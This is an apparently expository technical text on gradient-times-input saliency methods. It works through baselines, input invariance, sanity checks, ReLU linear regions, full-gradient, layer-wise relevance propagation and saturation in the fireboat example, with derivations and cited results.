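b′ = b − (w_1·m_1 + … + w_n·m_n)

The new model's output on the shifted input is

b′ + w_1·(x_1 + m_1) + … + w_n·(x_n + m_n) = b + w_1·x_1 + … + w_n·x_n = F(x)

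Every prediction stays the same, and so do the weights, but the score for feature i becomes

w_i·x′_i = w_i·x_i + w_i·m_i

So each score moves by w_i·m_i. If a model gives temperature a weight of 2 per degree, temperature gets a score of 40 on a 20 °C day. Switching to kelvin adds 273.15 to the input and raises the score to 586.3, although the prediction is the same.

The same thing works in a neural network. Each first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of the features plus a bias, so changing the biases can cancel any fixed shift in the features. The layers above then receive the same values as before. The derivative with respect to each feature x_i also stays the same, so that feature's score changes by m_i·∂F/∂x_i.

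Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, demonstrated this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on images whose pixels ran from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then made a copy for pixels that ran from −1 to 0, in which only the first-layer biases were different. Both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly, and their plain gradient maps were identical. Their gradient times input maps were not. If g is the derivative at a pixel, which is the same in both networks, the scores are:

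| Pixel | Score when pixels run from 0 to 1 | Score when pixels run from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| White, in the pen stroke | 1 × g = g | 0 × g = 0 |
| Black, in the background | 0 × g = 0 | −1 × g = −g |

With the first scale, the map can show only the digit. With the second, it also scores the background but leaves the whitest parts of the digit blank. Both networks compute the same function of the picture, so the difference cannot come from anything they learned.

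Kindermans and colleagues conclude that gradient times input is unreliable because it violates input invariance, their requirement that a change that does not affect the model should not affect the explanation. Each map can also be considered correct relative to its own baseline. Zero means black on the first scale and white on the second, so the shift changed the baseline from an all-black image to an all-white one. But this is little help to a user who never chose a baseline and may not know how the software scales its pixels.

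### Pixels that can never get a score

If a feature is zero, its score is zero, whatever its derivative. In *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, Brocki and Chung (2020) put a black box on a random half of 4,000 photographs and trained a small network to detect the box, which it did with 99.8% accuracy on test images. Only the box is relevant to this task, but every black pixel inside it scored zero.

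Their experiments used Rectified Gradients, a method that discards small values during the backward pass and then multiplies the result by the input. The zeros come from the final multiplication, so gradient times input would give them too. When Brocki and Chung left out that step, the maps highlighted the box. They found the same problem with sunglasses in photographs of faces. The original maps highlighted the area around the dark lenses instead of the lenses.

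Rescaling the pixels only changes which colour disappears from the map. Many image classifiers take pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5, so zero is a middle grey. On one such classifier, the maps suppressed the grey plumage of great grey owls.

Empty space can matter too. Filling in the gap at the top of an open handwritten 4 makes it look like a 9. In the 2016 experiments on noisy digits, the plain gradient marked this gap as important. If the background is zero, gradient times input assigns the gap zero attribution, however large the gradient is there.

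### What an explicit baseline repairs

The natural repair is to state the baseline x̄ and multiply the derivative by the distance from it:

R_i = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∂F/∂x_i

If the pixel scale and the baseline shift by the same amount, the distance between them is still (x_i + m_i) − (x̄_i + m_i) = x_i − x̄_i, so the scores do not change. This holds for any fixed shift, including one that differs from pixel to pixel. In a linear model, the scores are also exact when removing features means setting them to their baseline values, by the same argument as for setting them to zero.

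This works only if the baseline keeps its meaning. Kindermans and colleagues ran integrated gradients on both versions of their digit network. The maps differed with an all-zero baseline but agreed when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the data. That value is 0 on one scale and −1 on the other, so this baseline always means black. They then added a checkerboard pattern to every image and adjusted the biases to cancel it. A black image would now have the checkerboard on it too, so a uniform baseline no longer represented black, and the pattern appeared in the maps. PatternAttribution was unaffected because adding a constant to the data does not change covariances.

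They went further and showed that a shift can produce almost any map someone wants. To give a chosen image the scores ŝ_i, one solves (x_i + m_i)·∂F/∂x_i = ŝ_i for the shift:

m_i = ŝ_i / (∂F/∂x_i) − x_i

Kindermans and colleagues used a drawing of a cat as the target and limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction, so that the digit stayed visible. The explanation of the digit then showed a cat, although the network's predictions had not changed. Anyone who can alter the preprocessing and the biases can therefore manipulate the explanation without affecting the accuracy. The manipulation would be fairly obvious on an image, but they worry that it would be harder to spot with audio or text, where people cannot easily check the map by eye.

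Using an explicit baseline requires choosing what "absent" means. Any pixel that matches its baseline scores zero, so a black baseline gives zero to black pixels and a white baseline gives zero to white ones. A blurred copy of the image or an average over many images has the same problem with different pixels. A white or grey baseline could give the black box a nonzero score, but choosing one for that reason requires knowing roughly what the network detects. The mathematics cannot determine which baseline to use, because each gives correct scores for a different comparison.

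### How much of the map is the photograph

A map can also look convincing simply because multiplying by the input copies the photograph into it, the concern Ancona and colleagues raised. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested how much the maps depend on the network. They replaced the weights of an Inception V3 photograph classifier with random numbers, in 17 stages from the output layer down to the input, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. Replacing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that shows what it learned should change a great deal.

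In "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", the result for gradient times input depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird was still recognisable by eye after several blocks of layers were randomised, and the maps also remained similar when measured by the rank correlation between the absolute values of their scores. But when the signs were kept, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. On Inception V3, this signed correlation followed the same curve as that of the plain gradient, which the paper counts as passing the test.

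In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so it has learned nothing useful about what the digits look like. The signs in the gradient times input maps changed, but the digit was still clearly visible. They warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

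To find out why, they multiplied the same photograph by two unrelated lists of random numbers in place of the gradient, and found that the photograph dominated both products. For example, suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are 1 and the rest are 0, and we multiply the image by two separate lists of random numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1. The correlation between the two resulting maps is zero on average if we keep the signs, but about 0.71 if we take absolute values, even though the maps have only the image in common.

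This is a good reason not to judge a map by its looks, but it isn't evidence that the scores are wrong. The two lists of random numbers could be the weights of two linear models, and gradient times input would then be exact for both. Black pixels contribute nothing in either model, relative to a black baseline. So correct attributions for two unrelated models can look alike, and a test that treats this similarity as a failure would reject correct attributions. The paper's best-known conclusion is that some popular methods do not depend on the model at all. That fits Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient whose maps barely changed, but not the signed scores of gradient times input.

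Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, add that random numbers are a poor model of a trained network's gradient. In the networks they studied, the scores add up to roughly a multiple of the logit, so a large logit requires the gradient and the input to be aligned. They put this alignment at 0.1 to 0.2 for the predicted class, compared with about 0.01 for two unrelated lists of 10,000 numbers. A trained network's map is therefore more than the image multiplied by noise.

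They agree that the maps show too much of the image. They computed maps for several digits, including 5 and 7, from an image of a 3, and the 3 was clearly visible in every map they show. Their solution makes the classes compete for pixels. A positive score stays only if it is higher than the same pixel's score for every other class, and a negative score stays only if it is lower than all the others. All other scores become zero. In a randomised network with k classes, each class is equally likely to have the highest or lowest score for a pixel, so a pixel keeps its score with probability about 1/k. With 1,000 classes, that leaves about one pixel in a thousand, and the maps did become almost blank when they randomised any layer of VGG-19, another image classifier.

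This fix passes the test, but it is unclear whether it improves the explanation. The competition would empty the map of a random network even if the surviving scores for a trained network were no more accurate than before. It also deletes scores that correctly describe contributions to the logit because the pixel contributed more to another class. That makes sense for explaining why the network chose this class over the others, but subtracting the average logit, as Shrikumar and colleagues do, addresses a similar question without discarding any pixels. The competition also requires one backward pass per class, so the method loses much of its speed.

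Passing the test is weak evidence. A method that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would pass, because any change to the weights would completely change its map. Researchers still use the test to support new methods. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the layers of a new image classifier and takes the low similarity between the maps as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model actually uses. Low similarity does show that the map depends on the weights, but such a map can still highlight the wrong regions.

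## A small ReLU network worked by hand: linear regions, biases and relevance propagation

Most image classifiers get their nonlinearity from the ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so the proofs about linear models carry over to it one piece at a time. The following network, with two features and three hidden units, is small enough to show where they stop working:

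h_1 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1)

h_2 = ReLU(x_1 − 2·x_2 + 1)

h_3 = ReLU(−x_1 + x_2)

F = 3·h_1 + 2·h_2 − h_3 + 0.5

The constants −1, 1 and 0.5 are biases, which a network learns during training and adds whatever the input is.

At x = (3, 1), the sums inside the three ReLUs are 3, 2 and −2. The first two units are active and output 3 and 2, while the third outputs 0. The network's output is therefore

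F = 3·3 + 2·2 − 0 + 0.5 = 13.5

A ReLU has a derivative of 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not. In the backward pass, h_1 adds 3 × (1, 1) to the gradient, h_2 adds 2 × (1, −2), and h_3 adds nothing. The gradient is (5, −1), so gradient times input gives 3 × 5 = 15 for the first input and 1 × (−1) = −1 for the second.

These scores add up to 14, which measures the effect of scaling the whole input slightly. Raising both features by 1%, for example, raises the output by 0.14. The sum differs from both the output, 13.5, and the change from the all-zero baseline, 11. The second unit stays active at (0, 0), and the output there is 2.5.

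### Linear regions

If the input moves a little, the same two units stay active. As long as they do, we can drop the ReLUs and simplify:

F = 3·(x_1 + x_2 − 1) + 2·(x_1 − 2·x_2 + 1) + 0.5 = 5·x_1 − x_2 − 0.5

The inputs that share a pattern of active units form a linear region, and the network is one fixed linear function plus a constant on each region. The boundaries are the lines on which the sum inside a ReLU is zero, here x_1 + x_2 = 1, x_1 − 2·x_2 = −1 and x_1 = x_2. Three such lines cut the plane into seven regions. On paper there are eight patterns of active and inactive units, but no input switches off all three at once. Three of the regions matter here:

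| Active units | F in the region | Inputs in the region or on its edge |
|---|---|---|
| h_1 and h_2 | 5·x_1 − x_2 − 0.5 | (3, 1) and (3, 0) |
| h_1 and h_3 | 4·x_1 + 2·x_2 − 2.5 | (0, 1) |
| h_2 only | 2·x_1 − 4·x_2 + 2.5 | (0, 0) |

Setting x_2 to zero moves the input to (3, 0), which is in the same region. The output rises from 13.5 to 14.5, which matches its score of −1. Setting x_1 to zero instead takes the input out of the region. As x_1 falls from 3 to 1, the slope is 5 and the output falls by 10. At 1, the second unit switches off, the third switches on, and the slope becomes 4, so the output falls by another 4 as x_1 goes from 1 to 0. The total fall is 14, which the score of 15 overstates by 1.

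Gradient times input is therefore exact for any removal that leaves the input in its region, by the same proof as for linear models. Beyond the boundary, it still uses the function from the first row of the table. At (0, 0) that function gives −0.5, but the true value is 2.5. This error of 3 is the difference between 14 and 11.

Integrated gradients takes the other regions into account. The straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1) crosses into the region of the input a quarter of the way along, at (0.75, 0.25). The gradient is (2, −4) before that point and (5, −1) after it, so we can multiply the distance covered in each region by the gradient there:

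- x_1: 0.75 × 2 + 2.25 × 5 = 12.75
- x_2: 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × (−1) = −1.75

These scores add up to 11, as completeness requires. They predict that removing x_2 alone would raise the output by 1.75. The actual rise is 1, which gradient times input predicts more accurately.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, use the same calculation to compute integrated gradients exactly on larger networks. Their algorithm follows the line through each layer and splits it wherever a ReLU switches. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows like d^l for l layers of d units. However, they find that most ReLUs never switch along a given line, and the algorithm often finishes in seconds on networks with over 60,000 units.

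They then checked the usual sampled approximation on three classifiers of small colour photographs. Even with enough points for the scores to add up to roughly the right total, the individual scores were off by 25–45% on average. Passing the completeness check doesn't guarantee accurate scores, because errors in different features can cancel in the sum.

### What the biases contribute

The scores of 15 and −1 miss the output by −0.5, which is the constant of the region. It comes from the biases. The first hidden unit's bias of −1 reaches the output with weight 3, the second unit's bias of 1 reaches it with weight 2, and the last bias goes straight to the output:

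3 × (−1) + 2 × 1 + 0.5 = −0.5

The same accounting works for a ReLU network of any depth. Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, write each ReLU layer as a matrix that multiplies active units by 1 and inactive units by 0. For a given input, every layer then multiplies by fixed matrices and adds a bias. In the example, the output weights (3, 2, −1) become (3, 2, 0), because the third unit is inactive. Multiplying them by the first-layer weights gives the gradient, (5, −1), and multiplying them by the hidden biases, (−1, 1, 0), gives −1. With more layers there are more matrices to multiply, but the result is still one linear function of the input and the biases. Inside a region, this gives

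F(x) = ∇F(x)·x + sum of b_k · ∂F/∂b_k over all biases

Each bias's score, like each feature's, is thus its value times the derivative of the output with respect to it. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, derived this equation by treating each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. They call the gradient together with the bias scores the full-gradient. In the example, it consists of the gradient (5, −1) and the bias scores −3, 2, 0 and 0.5.

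The equation also covers nonlinearities other than ReLU if one adds what Srinivas and Fleuret call implicit biases. For any smooth function f at a particular z, the implicit bias is the remainder f(z) − f′(z)·z. This remainder is zero for a ReLU. They also count the running averages in batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values using statistics from the training data, as biases, and observe that these are often much larger than the ordinary biases.

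The bias scores sum to F(x) − ∇F(x)·x, so their total depends only on the function the network computes, but the individual scores also depend on how the network is written. For a pixel value that is never negative, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x + 5) − 5 are the same function, yet the first has no bias and the second has bias scores of 5 and −5. These cancel in the sum, but in a map of their sizes the second network's biases would look very important. This seems a serious drawback for interpreting individual bias scores.

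### Why one number per feature is not enough

Srinivas and Fleuret use the biases to argue that two reasonable requirements for an attribution map conflict. The first, weak dependence, is that the map should stay the same within a linear region, because the network applies the same linear function throughout. The plain gradient satisfies this. The second is a looser form of completeness than the one used so far. It requires only that some fixed formula can recover the output from the map and the input, whether or not that formula adds up the scores.

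The proof is a counting argument. With n features, the function on one region has n weights and a constant, so it has n + 1 numbers, while a map has only n. Two different functions must therefore share the same map, and by weak dependence they share it throughout the region. Any formula that uses only the map and the input then returns the same output for both, but two different linear functions cannot agree on a whole region. In the example, when the last bias changes from 0.5 to 7, the gradient stays (5, −1) but every output rises by 6.5, so we cannot compute the output from the gradient alone.

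Measuring completeness from a baseline does not always remove the conflict. The constant cancels from F(x) − F(x̄) if the input and the baseline lie in the same region, or if the network has no biases. Otherwise, each region has its own constant, and the two may not cancel.

The proof has a small gap. Counting alone does not force two functions to share a map, because one can pack n + 1 real numbers into n by interleaving their digits. The argument also needs the map to vary continuously with the weights and the constant. The gap hardly matters in practice, since an attribution map that encoded a second number in its decimals would not be useful.

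The conclusion is also less restrictive than it sounds, because reporting the gradient and one extra number, F(x) − ∇F(x)·x, satisfies both demands. In the example, these are (5, −1) and −0.5. Gradient times input satisfies neither demand on a network with biases, since its scores change as the input moves within a region and do not reveal the constant. The full-gradient satisfies both, but it uses a number for every bias, and those numbers are useful only if where the biases act is informative in itself.

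Srinivas and Fleuret also think completeness gives integrated gradients a defect. They construct a function that equals x_1 + 3·x_2 when both features are at most 1 and 3·x_1 + x_2 when both are above 1. At (4, 4), integrated gradients scores the features 10 and 6. At (1.5, 1.5), it scores them 2.5 and 3.5, which reverses the order although the same linear function applies at both inputs. They find this counter-intuitive because the output is more sensitive to x_1 in both cases.

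Integrated gradients instead accounts for the change in the output from its baseline value to its present one. When the input is closer to the baseline, the first region covers a larger share of the path between them, so its weights should count for more.

### Testing maps that include the biases

An image network applies the same bias at every position of a layer, so the scores for that bias form a small map with the layout of the image. Srinivas and Fleuret's FullGrad method uses these maps to turn the full-gradient into a picture. It takes absolute values, rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, enlarges it to the size of the image, and adds all the maps to the one from gradient times input. They acknowledge that the result no longer adds up to the output.

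Their main test blackens the pixels that a method ranks lowest and measures how far the output moves, as a fraction of its original value. A good method should find pixels whose removal makes little difference. On ImageNet photographs and a VGG-16 classifier, FullGrad moved the output least, ahead of the plain gradient, integrated gradients and two other methods. They show this result only as curves, but they give figures for the same test on handwritten digits:

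| Share of pixels blackened | Random order | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | FullGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Integrated gradients scores best here, but the test is biased towards it. With a black baseline, it gives black pixels a score of zero, so the pixels it ranks lowest are mostly black already and blackening them changes nothing. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect something similar, since digit images are nearly all black and white.

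In another test, they removed pixels to turn an 8 into a 3 and measured the change in the log-odds between the two digits. FullGrad scored 8.26, less than the plain gradient's 11.92. A version of FullGrad that kept the signs scored 12.93, but the ranking is unreliable because the results varied widely between images (standard deviations of about 18 to 21). Neither table includes gradient times input, so the figures do not show how much the bias maps add to it.

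Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, doubts that the bias scores add much. She proposes replacing them with gradient times activation, the same product computed at hidden units instead of features. In the worked network, this gives the hidden units scores of 9, 4 and 0 and leaves 0.5 for the last bias. She reports that these scores produce better maps than the biases do.

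She also set all the biases to zero in more than 20 ImageNet networks to measure how much classifiers depend on them. This ruined most of the modern networks. The networks without batch normalisation, such as AlexNet and VGG-16, were the exceptions, and only one of them lost more than 1% of its performance. For a photograph of a gazelle, ResNet-50's score for the correct class was 18.3, but gradient times activation summed to a negative number in many layers. The biases' share can therefore be much larger in a real network than the −0.5 in the example, and the sum of the scores may be a poor guide to the output.

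### Relevance propagation on the same network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up a network's output layer by layer, working back to the input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* as a way to break a classification down into contributions from single pixels. The output unit's relevance is its own value. Each unit then passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to what each input added to the unit's sum.

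Write a_i for the value of unit i in the lower layer, w_ij for the weight from unit i to unit j in the layer above, and b_j for the bias of unit j. The basic rule is

R_i = sum over j of (a_i·w_ij / z_j) · R_j, where z_j = b_j + sum of a_i·w_ij over i

In the worked network, the output of 13.5 consists of 9 from h_1, 4 from h_2, 0 from h_3 and 0.5 from the last bias. Those are also the relevances they receive. The next step divides up the 9 and the 4:

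| Unit | Its sum | Relevance | To x_1 | To x_2 | To the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_1 | 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 | 9 | 3/3 × 9 = 9 | 1/3 × 9 = 3 | −1/3 × 9 = −3 |
| h_2 | 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 | 4 | 3/2 × 4 = 6 | −2/2 × 4 = −4 | 1/2 × 4 = 2 |
| Total | | 13 | 15 | −1 | −1 |

The features receive scores of 15 and −1, the same as with gradient times input. The hidden biases receive −1 and the last bias receives 0.5, matching their full-gradient scores.

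### Why the denominators cancel

The agreement is not obvious from the rule. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) even describes LRP as a method that does not use gradients. Also in 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues proved the equivalence by following relevance through two successive layers, and Kindermans and colleagues proved it by induction in their paper on noise and distractors.

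The claim is that every unit's relevance equals its value times the derivative of the output with respect to it, R_j = a_j · ∂F/∂a_j. This is true at the output, where the derivative is 1 and the relevance is F. Suppose that it is true for one layer. Substituting it into the rule gives the relevance in the layer below:

R_i = sum over j of (a_i·w_ij / z_j) · a_j · ∂F/∂a_j

If unit j is active, its ReLU returns its sum unchanged, so a_j equals z_j and the two cancel. If it is inactive, a_j is zero and the term disappears, just as the backward pass sends nothing through an inactive ReLU. What remains is

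R_i = a_i · (sum over active j of w_ij · ∂F/∂a_j) = a_i · ∂F/∂a_i

The last step is the chain rule. The claim therefore also holds for the layer below, and repeating the argument extends it down to the features, where a_i is x_i.

The proof also covers max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a small patch. LRP sends all the relevance to the unit with the largest value, and the gradient is 1 for that unit and 0 for the others. F must still be the value before any final sigmoid or softmax.

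The proof requires the bias to be part of z_j. It also requires the denominator to contain nothing else, whereas LRP software often adds a small number ε, with the same sign as z_j, to avoid dividing by something close to zero. Changing either of these, or the rule itself, changes the scores in the example:

| Version of LRP | x_1 | x_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biases in the denominator, no ε | 15 | −1 | 14 |
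| Biases left out of the denominator | 19.47 | −5.97 | 13.5 |
| Biases in the denominator, ε = 1 | 10.01 | −0.39 | 9.62 |
| Positive contributions only | 9.75 | 2.25 | 12 |

Leaving out the biases makes the scores add up to the output exactly, because the biases' share is redistributed to the features. But adding up exactly is a poor reason to prefer these scores, since x_2 gets −5.97 although removing it raises the output by only 1.

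A tiny ε makes almost no difference unless z_j is also tiny. Gradient times input gives the exact limit as ε goes to zero, without any division. But people also use large values. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* sets ε to 1 in the final layer and uses a different rule in the convolutional layers.

The last row of the table comes from such a rule, LRP-α1β0, which passes relevance only to inputs that made a positive contribution. In this example, a positive bias also receives a share. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) reports that the rule is recommended for ReLU layers, along with special input-layer rules that can give relevance to features with a value of zero. Here, α1β0 gives x_2 a positive score, although removing x_2 raises the output.

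Sarpong and Commey list the equivalence between LRP and gradient times input only for ReLU networks without biases, where it makes no difference whether the denominator includes them. For networks with biases, the equivalence depends on whether the software includes them in the denominator. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes an R package whose simple rule includes the bias, so on a ReLU network that rule returns gradient times input. Any test of this version of LRP on such a network also tests gradient times input, and the objections about noise and shifted pixel scales apply to both.

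### Other nonlinearities

For other nonlinearities, a_j is f(z_j), and the fraction a_j / z_j no longer cancels to 1 or 0. It stays in the product as f(z_j)/z_j. Ancona and colleagues use this to describe LRP in general: it is gradient times input with the derivative f′(z) at each nonlinearity replaced by the ratio f(z)/z. The two methods agree for ReLU because the ratio and the derivative are both 1 for positive z and both 0 for negative z. For tanh and the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, they differ:

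| z | tanh: ratio | tanh: derivative | Sigmoid: ratio | Sigmoid: derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50.25 | 0.25 |
| −0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −49.75 | 0.25 |

The ratio is still meaningful for tanh because tanh(0) = 0, which makes it the average slope between 0 and z. The sigmoid is 0.5 at zero, so its ratio is not an average slope and becomes very large in magnitude when z is close to zero. The ratio also changes sign as z passes through zero, although the sigmoid rises everywhere. A tiny change in the input can therefore turn a large positive score into a large negative one.

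Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions on digit classifiers with sigmoid or softplus units. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU that, like sigmoid, is above zero at z = 0. In both cases, the attributions concentrated on a few pixels. The researchers suspect the exploding ratio is the cause, since only ε limits its size.

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in place of gradient times input, avoids this problem by measuring both parts of the ratio from the baseline. In the version that Ancona and colleagues analyse, the factor at each nonlinearity is

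(f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

where z̄ is the unit's sum when the input is the baseline. This is an average slope for any nonlinearity. In the worked network, the baseline sums are −1, 1 and 0, so the factors are 3/4 for h_1, 1 for h_2 and 0 for h_3. The scores come out as 12.75 and −1.75, the same as integrated gradients, from a single backward pass. With one hidden layer the two methods always agree, because each unit's sum changes at a constant rate along the line from the baseline. In deeper networks they can differ, but Ancona and colleagues found them highly correlated, except in networks that multiply units together.

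## The fireboat photograph: the Taylor argument and its failure when the output is flat

In the small ReLU network, the sum of the scores differed from the change in output from the baseline by 3 because the gradient changed between zero and the input. A much larger error of the same kind occurs in a well-known example, a photograph of a fireboat, where the scores account for almost none of the output. Taylor's theorem is the usual justification for gradient times input, and its error term shows how this can happen.

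### Two versions of the Taylor argument

Taylor's theorem estimates a smooth function near a point from its value and derivatives at that point. Expanding F at the input x and using the result to estimate the output at zero gives F(0) ≈ F(x) − ∇F(x)·x, or

F(x) − F(0) ≈ ∇F(x)·x = R_1 + … + R_n

This version justifies only the total of the scores. To justify a single score, we set one feature to zero and leave the others alone:

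F(x) − F(x with x_i set to 0) ≈ x_i · ∂F/∂x_i = R_i

The left side is the occlusion score. Gradient times input is therefore an approximation to two different things, and it can be good at one and bad at the other. The errors are

(R_1 + … + R_n) − (F(x) − F(0)) = ½ · sum over all i and j of x_i·x_j · ∂²F/∂x_i∂x_j

R_i − (occlusion score of feature i) = ½ · x_i² · ∂²F/∂x_i²

In each case, the second derivatives are evaluated at some point between the original input and the input after the removal. The error in a single score depends only on the curvature in that feature, but the error in the total also depends on every pair of features. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has about 11.3 billion pairs, so the scores can be close to the occlusion scores and still add up to the wrong total.

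Both errors are small if the function is nearly straight between the two points, or if the features are close to zero. Halving the input roughly quarters the error if the curvature stays about the same.

The formulas need second derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks at the boundaries between its linear regions. Another expression for the error in the total works for both kinds of network:

∫₀¹ (∇F(x) − ∇F(αx))·x dα

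It compares the gradient at the input with the gradient at every point on the path to it. In the small ReLU network, the gradient was (2, −4) for the first quarter of the path and (5, −1) at the input (3, 1). The error is therefore ¼ × (3 × 3 + 3 × 1) = 3, as before.

### Expanding around a root instead

Bach and colleagues also used a Taylor expansion in their 2015 paper on LRP, and Montavon and colleagues (2017) developed it into a method called deep Taylor decomposition. They expand around a root point x̃, an input at which F is zero:

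F(x) ≈ ∇F(x̃)·(x − x̃)

The score of feature i is then (x_i − x̃_i) times the derivative at x̃. Gradient times input uses the derivative at x, so the two methods can disagree completely even if the root x̃ is the all-zero input.

Expanding around a root leaves no constant term, so the scores approximate the whole output. However, choosing the root is difficult, and the scores depend on it. For F = x_1·x_2 at (2, 5), every input with a zero in it is a root. Expanding around (0, 5) gives scores of 10 and 0, expanding around (2, 0) gives 0 and 10, and expanding around (0, 0) gives 0 and 0. Deep Taylor decomposition applies the expansion to one unit at a time, working backwards through the network. This makes roots easier to find but still requires choosing among them.

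### Three functions that bend

Three small functions show what can go wrong. Each is zero when its input is zero.

| Function and input | Rise in output from zero | Gradient times input | Gradient at zero, times input | Mean of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² at 3 | 9 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| x_1·x_2 at (2, 5) | 10 | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The slope of x² grows steadily from 0 to 6 as x goes from 0 to 3. Gradient times input applies the final slope to the whole distance, which gives twice the true change. The product x_1·x_2 is linear in each feature separately, so both scores equal the occlusion scores. The only error is in their sum, which counts the product twice.

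Sundararajan and colleagues use the third function to show the opposite error. Its output rises with a slope of 1 until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets a score of zero, although only x could have caused the rise. The feature is saturated, meaning it has already had its full effect and small changes to it no longer change the output.

A ReLU that switches off can cause the same problem. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example with two features in which the output is 0.5 at the baseline and 0.1 when both features are −1. The output falls because the features switch off a ReLU that was active at the baseline. No gradient passes back through an inactive ReLU, so both features score zero. DeepLIFT instead assigns a third of the −0.4 change to one feature and two thirds to the other.

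With several features, a score of zero is sometimes defensible. Take F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x_1 − x_2) at (1, 1), where the output is 1. Removing either feature leaves the output at 1, because the other alone is enough, but removing both lowers it to 0. Gradient times input and occlusion both give each feature a score of zero, which correctly predicts the effect of each single removal but not of the joint one. Integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5, which correctly predicts the effect of the joint removal but not of the single ones. Large images contain a lot of this redundancy, so switching to occlusion may not help when the output is flat.

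### The fireboat

The post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog discusses a photograph that Inception, a 22-layer image classifier, correctly labels "fireboat" with a probability of 0.999961. The gradient times input scores for this probability add up to only 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. The map of these scores highlights pixels below a bridge, which seem unrelated to the fireboat.

To find the cause, the researchers multiplied all the pixel values by a number α and ran the network on the darkened images, from black at α = 0 to the original at α = 1. The probability jumped at low brightness and was nearly flat once α passed 0.2. The sum of the scores is the slope of the probability with respect to α at α = 1, where brightening the photograph by 1% would raise the probability by only about 0.00000046. The scores correctly describe the network near the photograph, but they don't explain how the probability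 rose from almost 0 to almost 1.

A user might not notice the problem, because the plotting code rescales each map for display. According to the post, the maps near full brightness would look almost black without this step. The highlighted pixels in those maps have tiny scores that are only larger than the rest.

The highlighted pixels could still matter to the network in a way people do not expect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) tested this in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* with a photograph that Inception labels "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. The plain gradient was largest to the left of the camera and above it. When they blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the network had not needed them for the label.

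### How much of the flatness comes from the softmax

The code in the post differentiates the probability, although the usual advice is to explain the logit. The softmax does account for most of the discrepancy, and we can calculate how much. For any softmax classifier, the gradient of a probability p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which compare the class with all the others combined. For the fireboat, p(1 − p) is 3.9 × 10⁻⁵. If the scores explained the log-odds instead, they would add up to

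4.6 × 10⁻⁵ / 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.2

The log-odds of "fireboat" are about 10.2 for the photograph and negative for a black image, where the probability is close to zero. They therefore rise by more than 10 from the black image to the photograph, and the scores add up to at most about 12% of that rise. Without the softmax's flattening, the total is still too small by a factor of at least eight, compared with a factor of 20,000 with it.

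Explaining the log-odds would not improve the map, however. It multiplies every pixel's score by the same number, which the rescaling for display cancels out, so the pixels below the bridge would stay just as prominent. Explaining the logit for "fireboat" alone could give a different map, because it leaves out the gradients of the other classes.

The 2016 paper gives more direct evidence that the softmax is not the only cause. Sundararajan and colleagues darkened 30 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs in the same way. The probability of the top class flattened for all of them, usually by about α = 0.2, even when its final value was well below 1. The scores before the softmax flattened too.

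To their surprise, the layers inside the network did too. In the deepest layer they examined, which has 50,176 units, the cosine distance between the activations for the darkened image and those for the original was less than 0.01 once α passed 0.6. The ordinary distance between the two sets of activations flattened as well, so the layer's values were not just growing in proportion, a change that cosine distance ignores.

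They also found saturation outside image classification. In a language model that predicts the next word, they scaled the vectors of the preceding words from zero to full size, and the probability of the predicted word was flat near full size. For example, the model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307 after "the shareholders claimed more". Integrated gradients gives "more" a score of 0.6609, which makes sense, while the gradient at the full input gives it −0.0009. The softmax cannot be responsible this time, because at p = 0.5307 the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.25, almost its maximum.

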